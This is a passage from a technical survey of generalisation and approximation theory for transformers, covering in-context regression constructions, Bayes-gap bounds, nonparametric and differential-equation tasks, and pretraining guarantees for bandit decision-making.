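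Unlike the network in the theorem, the trained network also had layer normalisation after every attention and feed-forward part, which this calculation ignores. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Like clipping, it limits the length of tokens, but it can greatly magnify differences between tokens whose entries are nearly equal. Implementations limit this magnification by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a typical constant of 10⁻⁵, each normalisation could magnify a difference by a factor of up to 316, and 24 of them would add as much as 138 to the logarithm. The trained network also had trainable linear maps before the first layer and after the last, but they add only about 1,500 parameters.

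### Softmax attention

The layer-wise argument also works for softmax attention, with almost the same constants. A head's output is still an average of the vectors Vhⱼ, because the weights sum to one. If every score changes by at most δ, the absolute changes in the weights sum to at most δ. Changing Q by E changes each score by at most ‖K‖·R²·‖E‖, and so changes the head's output by at most ‖K‖·‖V‖·R³·‖E‖, as before. The constant for changes in the input is at most 1 + B + B³R², which again does not depend on the context length. With B = R = 10, log(2Aκ) would still be about 200.

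Softmax attention depends less on clipping than ReLU attention does. It averages over tokens, and an average cannot be longer than its longest term, so attention multiplies the length of a token by at most 1 + B instead of cubing it. Without clipping between layers, the logarithm for the 12-layer example would be about 1,100, compared with 200 with clipping and 4 million for ReLU attention without clipping. In general, the logarithm would grow like L² instead of L.

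Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, prove a bound of this kind for a two-layer softmax transformer with no clipping between layers. They study ordinary regression on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where each sample is a single input with its label. The first of the network's P tokens holds the input, and the second attention layer uses the tokens as reference points spread over the cube. This layer predicts the target function's value at the input by taking a weighted average of the function's approximate values at the reference points, with most of the weight on points near the input.

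They cover the class of functions that the network can compute, using the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. If Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, a net of radius η/Λ in the parameter set gives a net of radius η for the functions. The logarithm of its size is at most p times a logarithm that contains Λ. With w for the largest allowed size of a single weight, their result is

log Cov(η) ≤ p·log(1,224,256·P⁴·D²²·w²⁶/η).

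For D = 64, P = 41, w = 10 and η = 1, this logarithm is 180. The constants of Bai and colleagues give 37 for two layers with B = R = 10, but the two parameter sets are very different. Shi and Liao limit individual entries, and a D × D matrix with entries of size w can stretch a vector by a factor of Dw, so each matrix in the network can contribute a factor of D as well as w. The tokens can also grow from one layer to the next. The sequence length P appears because the network has P + 2 heads in its first layer and an output map that reads all the final tokens.

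The logarithm in the bound has little effect on Shi and Liao's rate of convergence, even when it is large. Suppose the target function is α-Hölder, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points raised to the power α, with α at most 1. To approximate it within ε, the network needs on the order of ε^(−d/α) parameters, with weights as large as ε^(−2d/α)·log(1/ε). The logarithm of these weights grows only like log(1/ε). Balancing the approximation error against the covering-number term gives an expected squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+d))·log n, which is the best possible rate up to the logarithm. Shi and Liao fix the depth at two and improve accuracy by adding tokens and heads, which avoids the second factor of L.

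Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, study deep softmax transformers that predict the next token of a text. They divide the risk into an approximation error and a stochastic term. The training data are n independent documents, and in their theory they count only the prediction of the last token in each, so n has the same meaning as in Bai and colleagues' bound. Their bound also shows the dependence on vocabulary size, which they put at 30,000 to 100,000 in large language models, too large to treat as a constant.

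In Seo and Kim (2026), *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, the network estimates an unknown function from the N noisy examples in its context. The inputs lie near a mixture of curved surfaces of different dimensions. Seo and Kim construct a softmax transformer whose depth is of order log N and whose width and weight bound grow polynomially with N. The product over its layers would give a Lipschitz constant whose logarithm is of order (log N)². Depth would therefore contribute only logarithmic factors to the generalisation bound, but the number of parameters would still grow polynomially with N. Seo and Kim divide the risk of the pretrained network into four terms, which come from the limited number of examples in the context, the transformer's approximation error, the finite number of pretraining tasks and incomplete optimisation. A uniform bound over Θ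 can control only the term from the finite number of pretraining tasks.

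## Pretraining guarantees for in-context regression

The pretraining theorem compares the empirical minimiser θ̂ with the best transformer in Θ, but it gives no information about how good the best transformer is. To find out, Bai and colleagues construct weights θ₀ that carry out a known estimator, such as least squares, on the examples in the context. Classical statistics gives the risk of that estimator. Since the best risk in Θ is at most R(θ₀), with probability at least 1 − ξ

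R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ₀) + Õ(B_y²·√([L²·(MD² + DD′) + log(1/ξ)] / n)).

The minimiser θ̂ may compute its predictions in a completely different way from θ₀, and it may do better. The constructed weights θ₀ only prove that a low risk is possible, and they determine how large L, M, D, D′ and the weight bound B must be for Θ to contain them. If the construction makes these quantities larger than necessary, the guarantee requires more pretraining sequences, even if training never finds similar weights.

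### Gradient descent inside attention layers

For linear regression, the construction uses one attention layer for each step of gradient descent. Token j holds the input xⱼ, the label yⱼ (0 for the query), a running estimate w of the coefficients, a constant 1, and a marker tⱼ that is 1 for examples and 0 for the query. Every token has the same w, which starts at zero. A step of gradient descent on the squared error replaces w by

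w − (η/N)·Σⱼ (⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)·xⱼ,

where η is the step size. An attention head adds to each token an average of ReLU(⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩)·Vhⱼ, which already has nearly the right form. Choose Q and K so that the score is ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ, and choose V so that it writes −η·xⱼ into the coordinates that hold w. The ReLU removes negative scores, but a second head with all signs reversed restores them, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

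Without a correction, the query's missing label would enter the sum as a real label of 0. Subtracting a large multiple of 1 − tⱼ from both scores prevents this, because it makes them negative at the query and leaves them unchanged at the examples. The multiple has to exceed the largest possible residual, so the weight norm grows with the size of the predictions. A third head can shrink w slightly at each step, which turns least squares into ridge regression. After the last step, one more layer computes ⟨w, x⟩ for the query's x and writes it in place of the missing label.

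The number of steps depends on how well conditioned the inputs are. Write X for the matrix with rows x₁, …, x_N, and let κ_c be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/N. (This condition number has nothing to do with the κ in the log-diameter term.) With a suitable η, each step multiplies the squared distance to the least squares solution by at most 1 − 1/κ_c. If the inputs have length at most B_x and the solution has length at most B_w/2, then

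2κ_c·log(B_x·B_w/(2ε))

steps, rounded up, are enough to bring the prediction within ε of the least squares prediction. For ridge regression with penalty λ, the same formula holds after adding λ to both eigenvalues.

### Linear regression from start to finish

With N examples and d coefficients, the expected squared error of least squares exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order dσ²/N, where σ is the noise level. This is the optimal rate. To keep the numerical error of gradient descent below it, ε only has to be polynomially small in N and σ, and this costs a logarithmic number of layers. So the construction has

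- depth L of order κ_c·log(κ_c·N/σ), where κ_c is now the condition number of the input covariance;
- M = 3 heads per layer and no feed-forward part, so D′ = 0;
- token dimension D of order d;
- weight norm B of order √(κ_c·d).

Up to logarithms, L²MD² is then κ_c²d². Substituting this into the bound for θ̂ gives the main result. If N is at least of order d, up to logarithms, then with probability at least 1 − ξ over the n pretraining sequences

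R(θ̂) − E ½(y − ⟨w_P, x⟩)² ≤ Õ(√([κ_c²d² + log(1/ξ)] / n) + dσ²/N).

Here w_P is the best linear predictor for the task P, and the expectation also averages over tasks. The pretrained model is therefore compared with a linear predictor chosen with exact knowledge of each new task. The labels need not follow a linear model, because the comparison is only with the best linear predictor.

The first term comes from finite pretraining and the second from the finite context. For the second to dominate, we need κ_c·d/√n ≤ dσ²/N, or

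n ≥ κ_c²N²/σ⁴.

Bai and colleagues state the weaker condition n ≥ κ_c²N/σ², which does not follow from their bound. With κ_c = 1, N = 200 and σ = 0.5, their condition requires 800 sequences, but at n = 800 the pretraining term is still 28 times the context term. The corrected condition requires 640,000. The requirement is quadratic in N because the pretraining term falls like 1/√n and the context term like 1/N. Doubling the context length halves the context term, but reducing the pretraining term to match takes four times as many sequences.

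Even 640,000 is far too low as a practical figure because the Õ hides large factors, so the theorem is best read as a statement about rates. Take d = 20 with standard Gaussian inputs. The construction then needs about 30 layers and tokens of 43 coordinates, or about 500,000 parameters. Its log-diameter log(2Aκ) is about 480 if we clip tokens to length 10. If the labels lie between −3 and 3, then b₀ = 4B_y² = 36. With the unknown constant C set to 1, the bound on the pretraining error, 2·sup|X(θ)|, is about 72·√(2.4 × 10⁸/n). It falls to the context error, dσ²/N = 0.025, when n is about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences.

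### Sparse, mixed-noise and logistic tasks

The same argument works for any estimator that a transformer can implement. The table gives the results of Bai and colleagues, omitting constants, logarithms of N and the log(1/ξ) term. The last column, calculated from the previous two, gives the number of sequences at which the two errors are equal.

| Task | Layers | Heads | Pretraining error | Context error | Sequences needed |
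|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | κ_c | 3 | κ_c·d/√n | dσ²/N | κ_c²N²/σ⁴ |
| Linear, s non-zero coefficients | r²(1 + d/N) | 2 | r²·d·(1 + d/N)/√n | σ²·s·log d/N | r⁴d²(N + d)²/(σ⁴s²) |
| Linear, K noise levels | 1/σ_min² | K | K^(3/2)·d/(σ_min²·√n) | (σ_max²/σ_min^(2/3))·(log K/N)^(1/3) | K³d²N^(2/3)/(σ_min^(8/3)·σ_max⁴) |
| Logistic | log N | d³N | √(d⁵N/n) | d/N | d³N³ |

In the sparse case, r is the largest allowed length of the coefficient vector divided by σ. The estimator is the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. Each layer's feed-forward part handles the penalty. The context error depends on the number s of non-zero coefficients and only logarithmically on d, but d still appears in the pretraining error, because a token has to hold all d coordinates. (The printed theorem measures the excess over σ². Since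 the loss has a factor ½, the noise floor is σ²/2, and the construction supports this smaller value.)

For logistic regression, the gradient involves the sigmoid function, which a few ReLUs cannot reproduce exactly. The construction approximates the sigmoid by a sum of ReLUs, with one head for each, and needs about 1/ε² heads for an accuracy of ε. Because the loss is convex, the errors of successive steps only add up, whereas for a non-convex loss they could grow exponentially with depth. Even so, the formula d³N gives 320,000 heads per layer when d = 20 and N = 40. Because the number of heads depends on the context length N, the pretraining error does too, although the uniform bound itself does not contain N.

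No single ridge regression is right for the mixed-noise task, because the best penalty is λ = dσ²/N and σ takes one of K values that the model does not observe. The constructed transformer sets aside some of the examples for validation, runs K ridge regressions in parallel on the rest, and outputs a weighted average of those with nearly the lowest validation error. The selection step is a small finite-class problem, so with v validation examples, the union bound over K candidates gives an error of order √(log K/v). Setting the examples aside increases the error of each ridge regression by an amount of order v/N if N is proportional to d. The two errors are of the same order when v is of order N^(2/3)·(log K)^(1/3), which gives the rate in the table, (log K/N)^(1/3).

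### What the experiments test

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with d = 20 on five tasks. These were noiseless linear regression and linear classification with N = 40, noisy linear regression with N = 20 and σ equal to 0.1 or 0.5, and sparse regression with N = 10 and three non-zero coefficients. When trained on one task at a time, the transformers matched the best standard method on four of the five. On sparse regression they beat least squares and matched the Lasso for some penalties, but not for the best one.

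They also trained single networks on mixtures of tasks. A network trained on several noise levels came close to the best ridge regression at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, while a network trained at only one of these levels did well there and worse at the other. In a version with a GPT-2 architecture, which predicts at every position, the network trained on the mixture nearly matched ridge regression with the best penalty for each noise level, at every context length up to 40. With 20 examples, it did better over the two tasks than ridge regression with any fixed penalty λ. Another network did linear regression on numerical labels and classification on binary ones, and nearly matched the best method for each.

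These results support the theory's claim about θ₀, that one transformer of moderate size can have a risk close to the best possible on several tasks. They do not test the uniform bound, because each training step used new sequences, so there was no fixed training set and no gap between training and test error to measure. Nobody knows whether gradient training found weights that minimise the empirical risk.

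The experiments also don't show that trained networks work like the construction. With N = d = 20, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N range from nearly 0 to about 4, and the best λ is 0.25 at σ = 0.5 and 0.01 at σ = 0.1. The condition numbers for ridge regression are therefore about 17 and 400. The formula for the number of steps gives roughly 130 layers at σ = 0.5 and 3,000 at σ = 0.1 for a prediction within 0.1 of ridge regression's. These are upper bounds, and average inputs are easier than the worst ones. Still, a 12-layer network that matches ridge regression at σ = 0.1 is probably using a faster method than one plain gradient step per layer.

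### The part of the error that pretraining cannot remove

The table's context errors are not all of the same kind. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a classical identity that helps to sort them. Let f be the function behind a task, x the query, and g any predictor that uses only the context and the query. Let g_B be the Bayes predictor, which is the average of f(x) over all tasks, weighted by their probability given the context. Then

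E(f(x) − g)² = E(g − g_B)² + E(f(x) − g_B)².

The cross term vanishes because f(x) − g_B has mean zero given the context and the query. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance. Pretraining can reduce only the Bayes gap, because the posterior variance does not depend on the model.

Suppose the coefficients in linear regression have a Gaussian distribution. Then the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = dσ²/N, and for N much larger than d the posterior variance is about dσ²/N. No amount of pretraining would therefore lower the context error in the first row of the table. In the mixed-noise row, however, Bai and colleagues measure the excess over the Bayes risk, which already includes the posterior variance, so both errors in that row bound the Bayes gap. The slow rate (log K/N)^(1/3) thus comes from the validation method, not the difficulty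 of the problem, and a better construction would improve the guarantee without any change to the training.

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simpler network. It applies a feed-forward encoder with m outputs to each pair (xⱼ, yⱼ), averages the results over the context, and passes the average and the query to a second feed-forward network. This is attention with Q = K = 0, so that every example has the same weight. Given the task, the examples are independent and their order carries no information, so the Bayes predictor does not depend on the order either. The training loss includes a prediction after every example, not just at the end of the sequence. In terms of n sequences with N examples each, the expected Bayes gap is, up to logarithms, at most of order

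m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(nN) + 1/n,

where α is a Hölder exponent. The first term is the approximation error of a network with m features, and the other two come from finite pretraining. (They fall like 1/n and not 1/√n because of the squared loss.)

The denominator nN is legitimate even though the examples are not all independent samples, because the network makes a prediction at every position and the label noise is new each time. The function f is new only once per sequence, so a separate 1/n term remains however long the contexts are. Longer contexts therefore help offset the effect of a larger network on the bound, but they do not replace a variety of tasks.

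Choosing m to balance the first two terms gives (nN)^(−2α/(2α+d+1)) + 1/n. For d = 20 and α = 1, the first term decays very slowly, as (nN)^(−2/23). With the 19.2 million sequences of the earlier experiments and N = 40, it would still be about 0.17. The bound of Bai and colleagues has no such exponent because their construction uses the linear form of the task.

Wakayama and Suzuki also consider tasks of several types, such as a mixture of linear functions and polynomials, and show that uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast as the number of examples grows. The rest of the posterior variance is at most the minimax risk of the true type, which is the lowest worst-case risk any method could guarantee if it knew the type. If test inputs are distributed differently from pretraining inputs, the Bayes gap grows by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two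 distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other.

### Nonparametric regression on curved surfaces

Seo and Kim apply the recipe to their mixture of curved surfaces. Since the target function has no fixed form, the natural estimator uses only examples close to the query. Suppose that surface k has dimension d_k and receives a share q_k of the examples, and that the function has smoothness α_k on it. A window of radius h around the query then contains about N·q_k·h^(d_k) examples. The variance is the inverse of this number, and the squared bias is of order h^(2α_k). The best h makes the two equal, and averaging over the surfaces gives the error

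Σ q_k·(N·q_k)^(−2α_k/(2α_k + d_k)).

Seo and Kim prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. With N = 10,000 and α = 1, inputs on a single two-dimensional surface give an error of order 0.01, while inputs that fill a 20-dimensional space would give about 0.43.

The constructed transformer first estimates the surface's tangent plane at the query, then fits a polynomial in the coordinates of that plane. Its weights encode the dimension and smoothness of each surface and the right window size. This is possible because all tasks share the same surfaces and only the function changes. To find the plane, the network compares a grid of candidate shapes, which its weights also encode. The grid size is polynomial in N, but the exponent can be very large. For a two-dimensional surface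 in 20 dimensions, the bound on the number of candidates is of order N⁵⁶ if α is at most 1, and N⁴²⁵⁶ if α is between 1 and 2.

A model can reach the optimal rate if the number of pretraining tasks is N^c·log N divided by the error above, where the constant c depends on the smoothness and the dimension of the surrounding space. For linear regression, the corresponding number was of order N². Seo and Kim show that, for the worst task distribution, no amount of pretraining can push the error below the optimal rate. The error can be lower for other distributions. For example, if every task had the zero function as its target, a model could learn to predict zero and make no error.

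### Differential equations

Ahmed and Yang replace the regression function with the solution of a differential equation. The equation has a known form, such as logistic growth, ẋ = rx(1 − x/K), but its coefficients and starting value vary from task to task. The vector ϑ contains these d unknown numbers, and x(ϑ, t) is the solution at time t. The context contains N noisy observations of the solution at random times. The transformer has to estimate ϑ or predict the solution at another time, possibly after the last observation.

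Gradient descent from an arbitrary start can fail here, because the squared error is usually not convex in ϑ. The constructed transformer therefore begins with a coarse search over a fixed net in the set of possible ϑ. It computes the average squared error over the context at each net point, selects one of the best points or a weighted average of several, and improves this choice by gradient descent. The analysis assumes that the population risk is strongly convex within some distance ρ of the true ϑ, and that it exceeds its minimum by at least γ at distances greater than ρ/4 from the true ϑ. If the empirical and population risks differ by at most γ/4 at the net points, the search gives a starting point within ρ/4 of the true ϑ, where gradient descent works.

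Ahmed and Yang use their Lemma 5, the sub-Gaussian bound with the logarithm of the diameter, to guarantee this accuracy. They apply it to the observations inside one context, and not to the pretraining tasks. The independent samples are the N observations, and the parameter is ϑ, the unknown part of the equation. The weights of the transformer play no part. Up to approximation errors, the differences between the two risks are at most of order

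b₀·√([d·log(2κ) + log(1/ξ)] / N) + σ²·√(log(1/ξ)/N),

where b₀ and κ describe how the squared error at one observation depends on ϑ. The second term comes from the squared noise, which is not sub-Gaussian. Since the squared noise does not depend on ϑ, Ahmed and Yang separate it from the rest of the loss and bound it with an inequality for sums of squared Gaussians.

The lemma is stronger than necessary for this step. The search evaluates the risk only on a net that does not depend on the data, so the union bound for finitely many models would be enough. The logarithm of the number of net points is at most d·log(1 + Δ/h), where Δ is the diameter of the set of possible ϑ and h is the radius of the net, so the union bound would give a similar result. Either way, the bound only sets a minimum context length. Once the search has found the right region, other arguments give the final error in ϑ,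 which is of order √(d·log N/N).

For pretraining, Ahmed and Yang use a different theorem, in which the samples are whole tasks and the parameter is the network's weights. It combines a single covering net with Bernstein's inequality and gives an error that falls like 1/n. The bound over ϑ can fail separately for each task, if the task's observations happen to be misleading, and the probability of this adds to the final risk. A longer context reduces that probability, but more pretraining does not. The bound over the weights holds or fails once, when the pretraining set is drawn, and a longer context does not help.

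The two also differ greatly in size. The equations in the experiments have three or four unknowns. With three unknowns and κ = 100, d·log(2κ) is only 16, so a few hundred observations can give a useful bound. The network has about 920,000 weights, and the largest pretraining set has 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) tasks. The ratio of weights to tasks is about 1.75 before multiplying by a logarithm, so the pretraining bound exceeds the largest possible error.

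In the experiments, the test error fell as the number of tasks or observations grew, and then levelled off. Networks trained with 128 observations also made good use of longer contexts at test time, which the theory does not predict because it fixes the context length. In one comparison, Ahmed and Yang trained a network on contexts of eight observations from an equation whose solution is linear in ϑ. Up to about 16 observations, the network nearly matched the Bayes estimate and did better than maximum likelihood, the method that the construction imitates. It had evidently learned from pretraining how ϑ varies across tasks, which the construction ignores. Beyond about 16 observations, maximum likelihood did better.

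## Pretraining guarantees for in-context decision-making

When a transformer chooses actions, its earlier choices affect what it sees next, whereas in regression the examples in the context do not depend on the transformer. The standard example is the bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees a random reward for that action only. It must therefore sometimes try actions whose value is uncertain. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected total reward of always taking the best action minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret is of order √T, the average loss per round tends to zero, whereas it stays constant if regret is proportional to T.

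### Imitating an expert

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, which they called a decision-pretrained transformer, to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. The pretraining environments were simulated, so the best action was known and could serve as the label. On new five-armed bandits, the transformer's regret matched that of standard algorithms designed to explore, although its training objective did not reward exploration.

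A short history usually doesn't determine the best action, so the transformer can learn at most the probability, given the history, that each action is the best one. Choosing actions at random with these probabilities is a classical algorithm called Thompson sampling, which explores because it keeps trying any action that may still be the best. Lee and colleagues prove that the pretrained transformer is equivalent to Thompson sampling, but they assume that it reproduces the conditional probabilities of the pretraining distribution exactly for every history. A generalisation bound has to replace this assumption with a statement about finitely many samples.

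Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, supply one. Each of their n samples is a whole trajectory of T rounds in a new environment from the task distribution π. Three policies matter, where h stands for the history together with the current state:

- P₀(a | h), the policy that gathered the trajectories;
- P_E(a | h), the probability of the expert's action given the history;
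- P_θ(a | h), the transformer's distribution over actions.

The expert labels every round of every trajectory with an action. It may use information that the transformer lacks, and P_E averages over this information. If the label is always the best action, P_E is Thompson sampling. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the algorithm that gathered the data, so P_E = P₀.

### Bounding an unbounded loss

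Pretraining maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, so the loss is −log P_θ(a | h), summed over the rounds. This loss is very large if the model gives almost no probability to an action that the expert takes. Clipping inside the transformer limits the loss in one round to at most 2R + log K if it keeps the scores that enter the final softmax between −R and R. But R has to be large, and with b₀ of order R the earlier uniform bound would be larger by a factor of order R than for a loss of constant order.

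Lin and colleagues avoid this by not bounding the loss at all. They bound the squared Hellinger distance between the model's action probabilities and the expert's,

H²(P_θ, P_E) = Σₐ (√P_θ(a | h) − √P_E(a | h))²,

which never exceeds 2. Fix θ and a round t. On trajectory i, let ℓᵢ = log(P_E(aᵢ | hᵢ)/P_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)), where aᵢ is the expert's action. Although ℓᵢ can be arbitrarily large, exp(−ℓᵢ/2) is then merely close to zero, and its expectation is

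E exp(−ℓᵢ/2) = E Σₐ √(P_θ(a | h)·P_E(a | h)) = 1 − ½·E H²(P_θ, P_E).

The trajectories are independent, so these expectations multiply. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the product of the exp(−ℓᵢ/2) is at most (1 − ½·E H²)ⁿ/ξ. Taking logarithms gives

E H²(P_θ, P_E) ≤ (1/n)·Σ ℓᵢ + (2/n)·log(1/ξ).

The first term on the right is the expert's log-likelihood minus the model's, per trajectory. If some θ in the class reproduces P_E, the maximum-likelihood θ̂ assigns the labels at least as high a likelihood as P_E does, so this term summed over the rounds is at most zero.

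Since θ̂ depends on the data, the inequality must hold for all θ at once. Lin and colleagues use a single net, but they measure distance by the largest change in any log-probability, over all actions and all histories. A small distance in this sense guarantees that the likelihood changes little on every possible dataset. Changing every score by at most δ changes each log-probability by at most 2δ, so the layer-by-layer sensitivity bound for transformers carries over with an extra factor of 2. The result is

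log Cov(ε) ≤ c·L²·D(MD + D′)·log(2 + max{B, L, R}/ε).

They take ε = 1/(nT)². This very fine net adds about 2·log(nT) to the logarithm for each parameter, or 34 when n = 100,000 and T = 200. From here on, Cov means the covering number at this radius. A union bound over the net and the T rounds then gives, for histories that P₀ generates,

E Σₜ H²(P_θ̂, P_E) ≤ c·T·log(Cov·T/ξ)/n.

### From small errors to lost reward

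Suppose a model departs from the expert with probability 0.001 in each round, and that its first departure puts it in unfamiliar situations where it loses the reward from that round and every later one. Over 200 rounds it loses about 19 rounds of reward on average. A model with the same error rate on 200 unrelated predictions would lose only 0.2 rounds of reward on average. In a bandit problem one wrong choice rarely spoils the later ones, but a general guarantee has to cover problems where it does.

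The proof compares the two policies one round at a time. Let the expert's policy P_E act in the first t rounds and the learned model in the rest. Going from t = 0 to t = T turns the model into the expert, and each step changes the choice in a single round. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, one such change alters the expected total reward by at most 2T times the Hellinger distance in that round. The total gap is therefore at most

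2T·Σₜ E H(P_θ̂, P_E),

where the histories come from P_E. The model's own histories no longer appear. The factor T accounts for them, because it allows the worst possible outcome in all rounds after a departure.

However, the likelihood argument controls the error on histories from P₀. To bound the error on histories from P_E, we weight each trajectory by the product of P_E(a | h)/P₀(a | h) over its rounds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then introduces a factor √Γ. The distribution ratio Γ is the average weight over trajectories that P_E generates, which equals 1 when the two policies agree and is larger otherwise.

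Putting the steps together, Lin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ξ the expected total rewards of the learned model and of P_E differ by at most

c·T²·√Γ·(√(log(Cov·T/ξ)/n) + √ε_real).

Here ε_real measures how far the best transformer in the class is from P_E. One factor of T comes from the possible size of the total reward, and the other comes from adding up the errors over T rounds.

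For algorithm distillation, we can avoid the second factor of T by applying the likelihood argument to whole trajectories instead of single rounds. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the likelihood ratio, leaving only the products of the action probabilities. If the class contains P_E, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories is at most of order log(Cov/ξ)/n. The reward gap is at most 2T times the unsquared distance, so it is at most of order T·√(log(Cov/ξ)/n).

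### The size of the distribution ratio

If P₀ chooses uniformly among K actions and P_E is deterministic, each round multiplies the weight by K, so Γ = Kᵀ. For K = 5 and T = 200 this is about 10¹⁴⁰, which no dataset could compensate for. Lin and colleagues suggest adding trajectories from the expert or from a similar algorithm. If a share α of the trajectories comes from P_E, no trajectory's weight can exceed 1/α, so Γ ≤ 1/α. With α = 0.1, the guarantee requires at most ten times as many trajectories as with expert data alone. The mixing has to be between whole trajectories, because a policy that follows the expert with probability α in each round only guarantees Γ ≤ (1/α)ᵀ.

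In theory, data from a poor policy are less of a problem with unlimited trajectories. Lee and colleagues show that the ideal model is the same for all data-gathering policies that have the same support and use no hidden information about the task. Γ measures how much the choice of policy matters when n is finite.

Lin and colleagues tested this on five-armed bandits with 100,000 trajectories, mixing Thompson sampling with uniform choices in different proportions. Less Thompson sampling in the data led to higher regret, consistent with the bound. But even with purely uniform data, the transformer imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 rounds, over which there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible action sequences. This is possibly because only the number of trials and successes of each arm matters in these bandits, not their order. Two policies can produce similar counts even if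 they rarely produce the same sequence. The ratio Γ compares sequences because the theorem allows for a model that treats every sequence differently.

### Regret for linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector a with d coordinates, and its reward is ⟨a, w⟩ plus noise, for an unknown w. LinUCB estimates w by ridge regression on the past rounds. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, with larger bonuses in directions with little data, and takes the action with the highest total. Lin and colleagues use a soft version, which feeds the totals into a softmax with a low temperature, because the original algorithm gives every action except the chosen one probability zero, and a softmax cannot match a log-probability of minus infinity.

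The constructed transformer solves the ridge regression by gradient descent, as in the constructions for in-context regression. The condition number can be of order T here, so plain gradient descent would need about T layers. An accelerated version, which adds momentum, reduces this to order √T, up to logarithms. With LinUCB as both expert and data-gatherer, Γ = 1, and the regret of the pretrained model is at most of order

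d√T·log T + T²·√(log(Cov·T/ξ)/n),  with log Cov = Õ(T^3.5·d²·K³·log n).

The first term is the regret of LinUCB, and the second is the extra regret from pretraining on finitely many trajectories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term falls to the size of the first when n is about T^6.5·K³, which is 9 × 10¹⁷ trajectories for T = 200 and K = 10. The whole-trajectory argument lowers the requirement to T^4.5·K³, or 2 × 10¹³ trajectories.

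In the corresponding experiment, a transformer with eight layers and four heads was trained on LinUCB's choices in 100,000 trajectories, with d = 5, K = 10 and T = 200. It had nearly the same regret as LinUCB and lower regret than Thompson sampling. The construction would use more than 40 layers for the ridge regression alone.

When the labels are the best actions instead, the pretrained model imitates Thompson sampling. The regret bound has the same form, with √Γ in front of the second term and a slightly different covering number. Both guarantees apply only to environments drawn from the pretraining distribution. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their transformers did not generalise well to shifted rewards or to more rounds than in training.

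### Training on the model's own histories

In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticise the exponential ratio and treat the mismatch as a problem to solve in training. A fixed policy generates the histories in training, whereas the transformer generates them in use. They therefore train in two phases, the first with histories from the fixed policy. In the second, the current transformer generates two thirds of the histories, so the training data change as the model does. In both phases, the simulator labels each round with the best action. In a comparison over 130 training iterations, switching to the mixed data after 50 gave better results than using the fixed policy throughout.

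Their generalisation bound replaces the ratio with distances. Let q be the share of histories from the fixed policy, and let θ̃ be the earlier version of the model that generated the rest. For a bounded Lipschitz loss, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most a complexity term plus a constant times

q·T·W₁(fixed policy, θ̂) + (1 − q)·T·W₁(θ̃, θ̂),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the histories that two policies produce. The second distance is small once training has settled down. This grows only linearly in T for given distances, but it is harder to use than the bound with Γ. The distances depend on the final model, so nobody can evaluate them before training. And with q fixed at one third, the first term does not vanish however much data there is. (The complexity term also divides by nT, although the rounds of one trajectory are not independent samples.)

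With a rich enough class and unlimited data, the mismatch would disappear. Wang and colleagues show that the ideal predictor, which gives the best possible answer for each history separately, minimises the expected loss whatever policy generates the histories. Adding the model's own histories to the training data therefore helps because data and capacity are limited, and it focuses both on the histories the model will encounter in use.

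The ideal predictor can still make bad decisions if the training loss doesn't suit the task. For example, suppose a seller sets a price x in each round and faces one of two equally likely demand curves, 10 − 5x or 4 − x, with the same random noise. The best prices are 1 and 2, respectively. Under squared loss, the ideal prediction is their average, 1.5. Expected demand at that price is 2.5 on both curves, so the two curves remain equally likely after each sale and the seller charges 1.5 forever. This loses 1.25 in expected revenue per round on the first curve and 0.25 on the second. Wang and colleagues prove that such examples exist for pricing and linear bandits, with regret proportional to T in every environment. Log-loss on a finite set of actions avoids this problem because the model samples from its predicted probabilities.

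In their experiments, however, linear regret never appeared. They suggest that small errors in the trained model act as exploration. For k possible environments, they bound the regret by the order of

δ·T + (log k)/I,

where δ is the reward that the model's errors cost per round and I is the least information that a round provides for telling two environments apart. A perfect copy of the ideal predictor has δ = 0 but may also have I = 0. On four kinds of problem, the transformers had lower regret over 100 rounds than the standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge of the task distribution that the transformers gained in pretraining, and to their greedier choices, which pay off over short horizons.

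If the recorded actions are poor and nobody can supply better labels, imitation will reproduce a poor policy. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, instead train a transformer to estimate the value of each action from the recorded rewards. The statistical term in their general bound is of order √G·T²·n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories and 1/G is a lower limit on how often the data cover the relevant histories. The bound therefore requires good coverage rather than good recorded actions. But G refers to whole histories, so it can also grow exponentially with T. The statistical term also shrinks slowly with n, and halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories.

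### Transformers that run experiments

In the adaptive experiments of Li and Simchi-Levi, the action is the assignment of a person to treatment or control, and the goal is a precise estimate of the average treatment effect. The most efficient design is Neyman allocation, which assigns treatment with probability

s₁/(s₀ + s₁),

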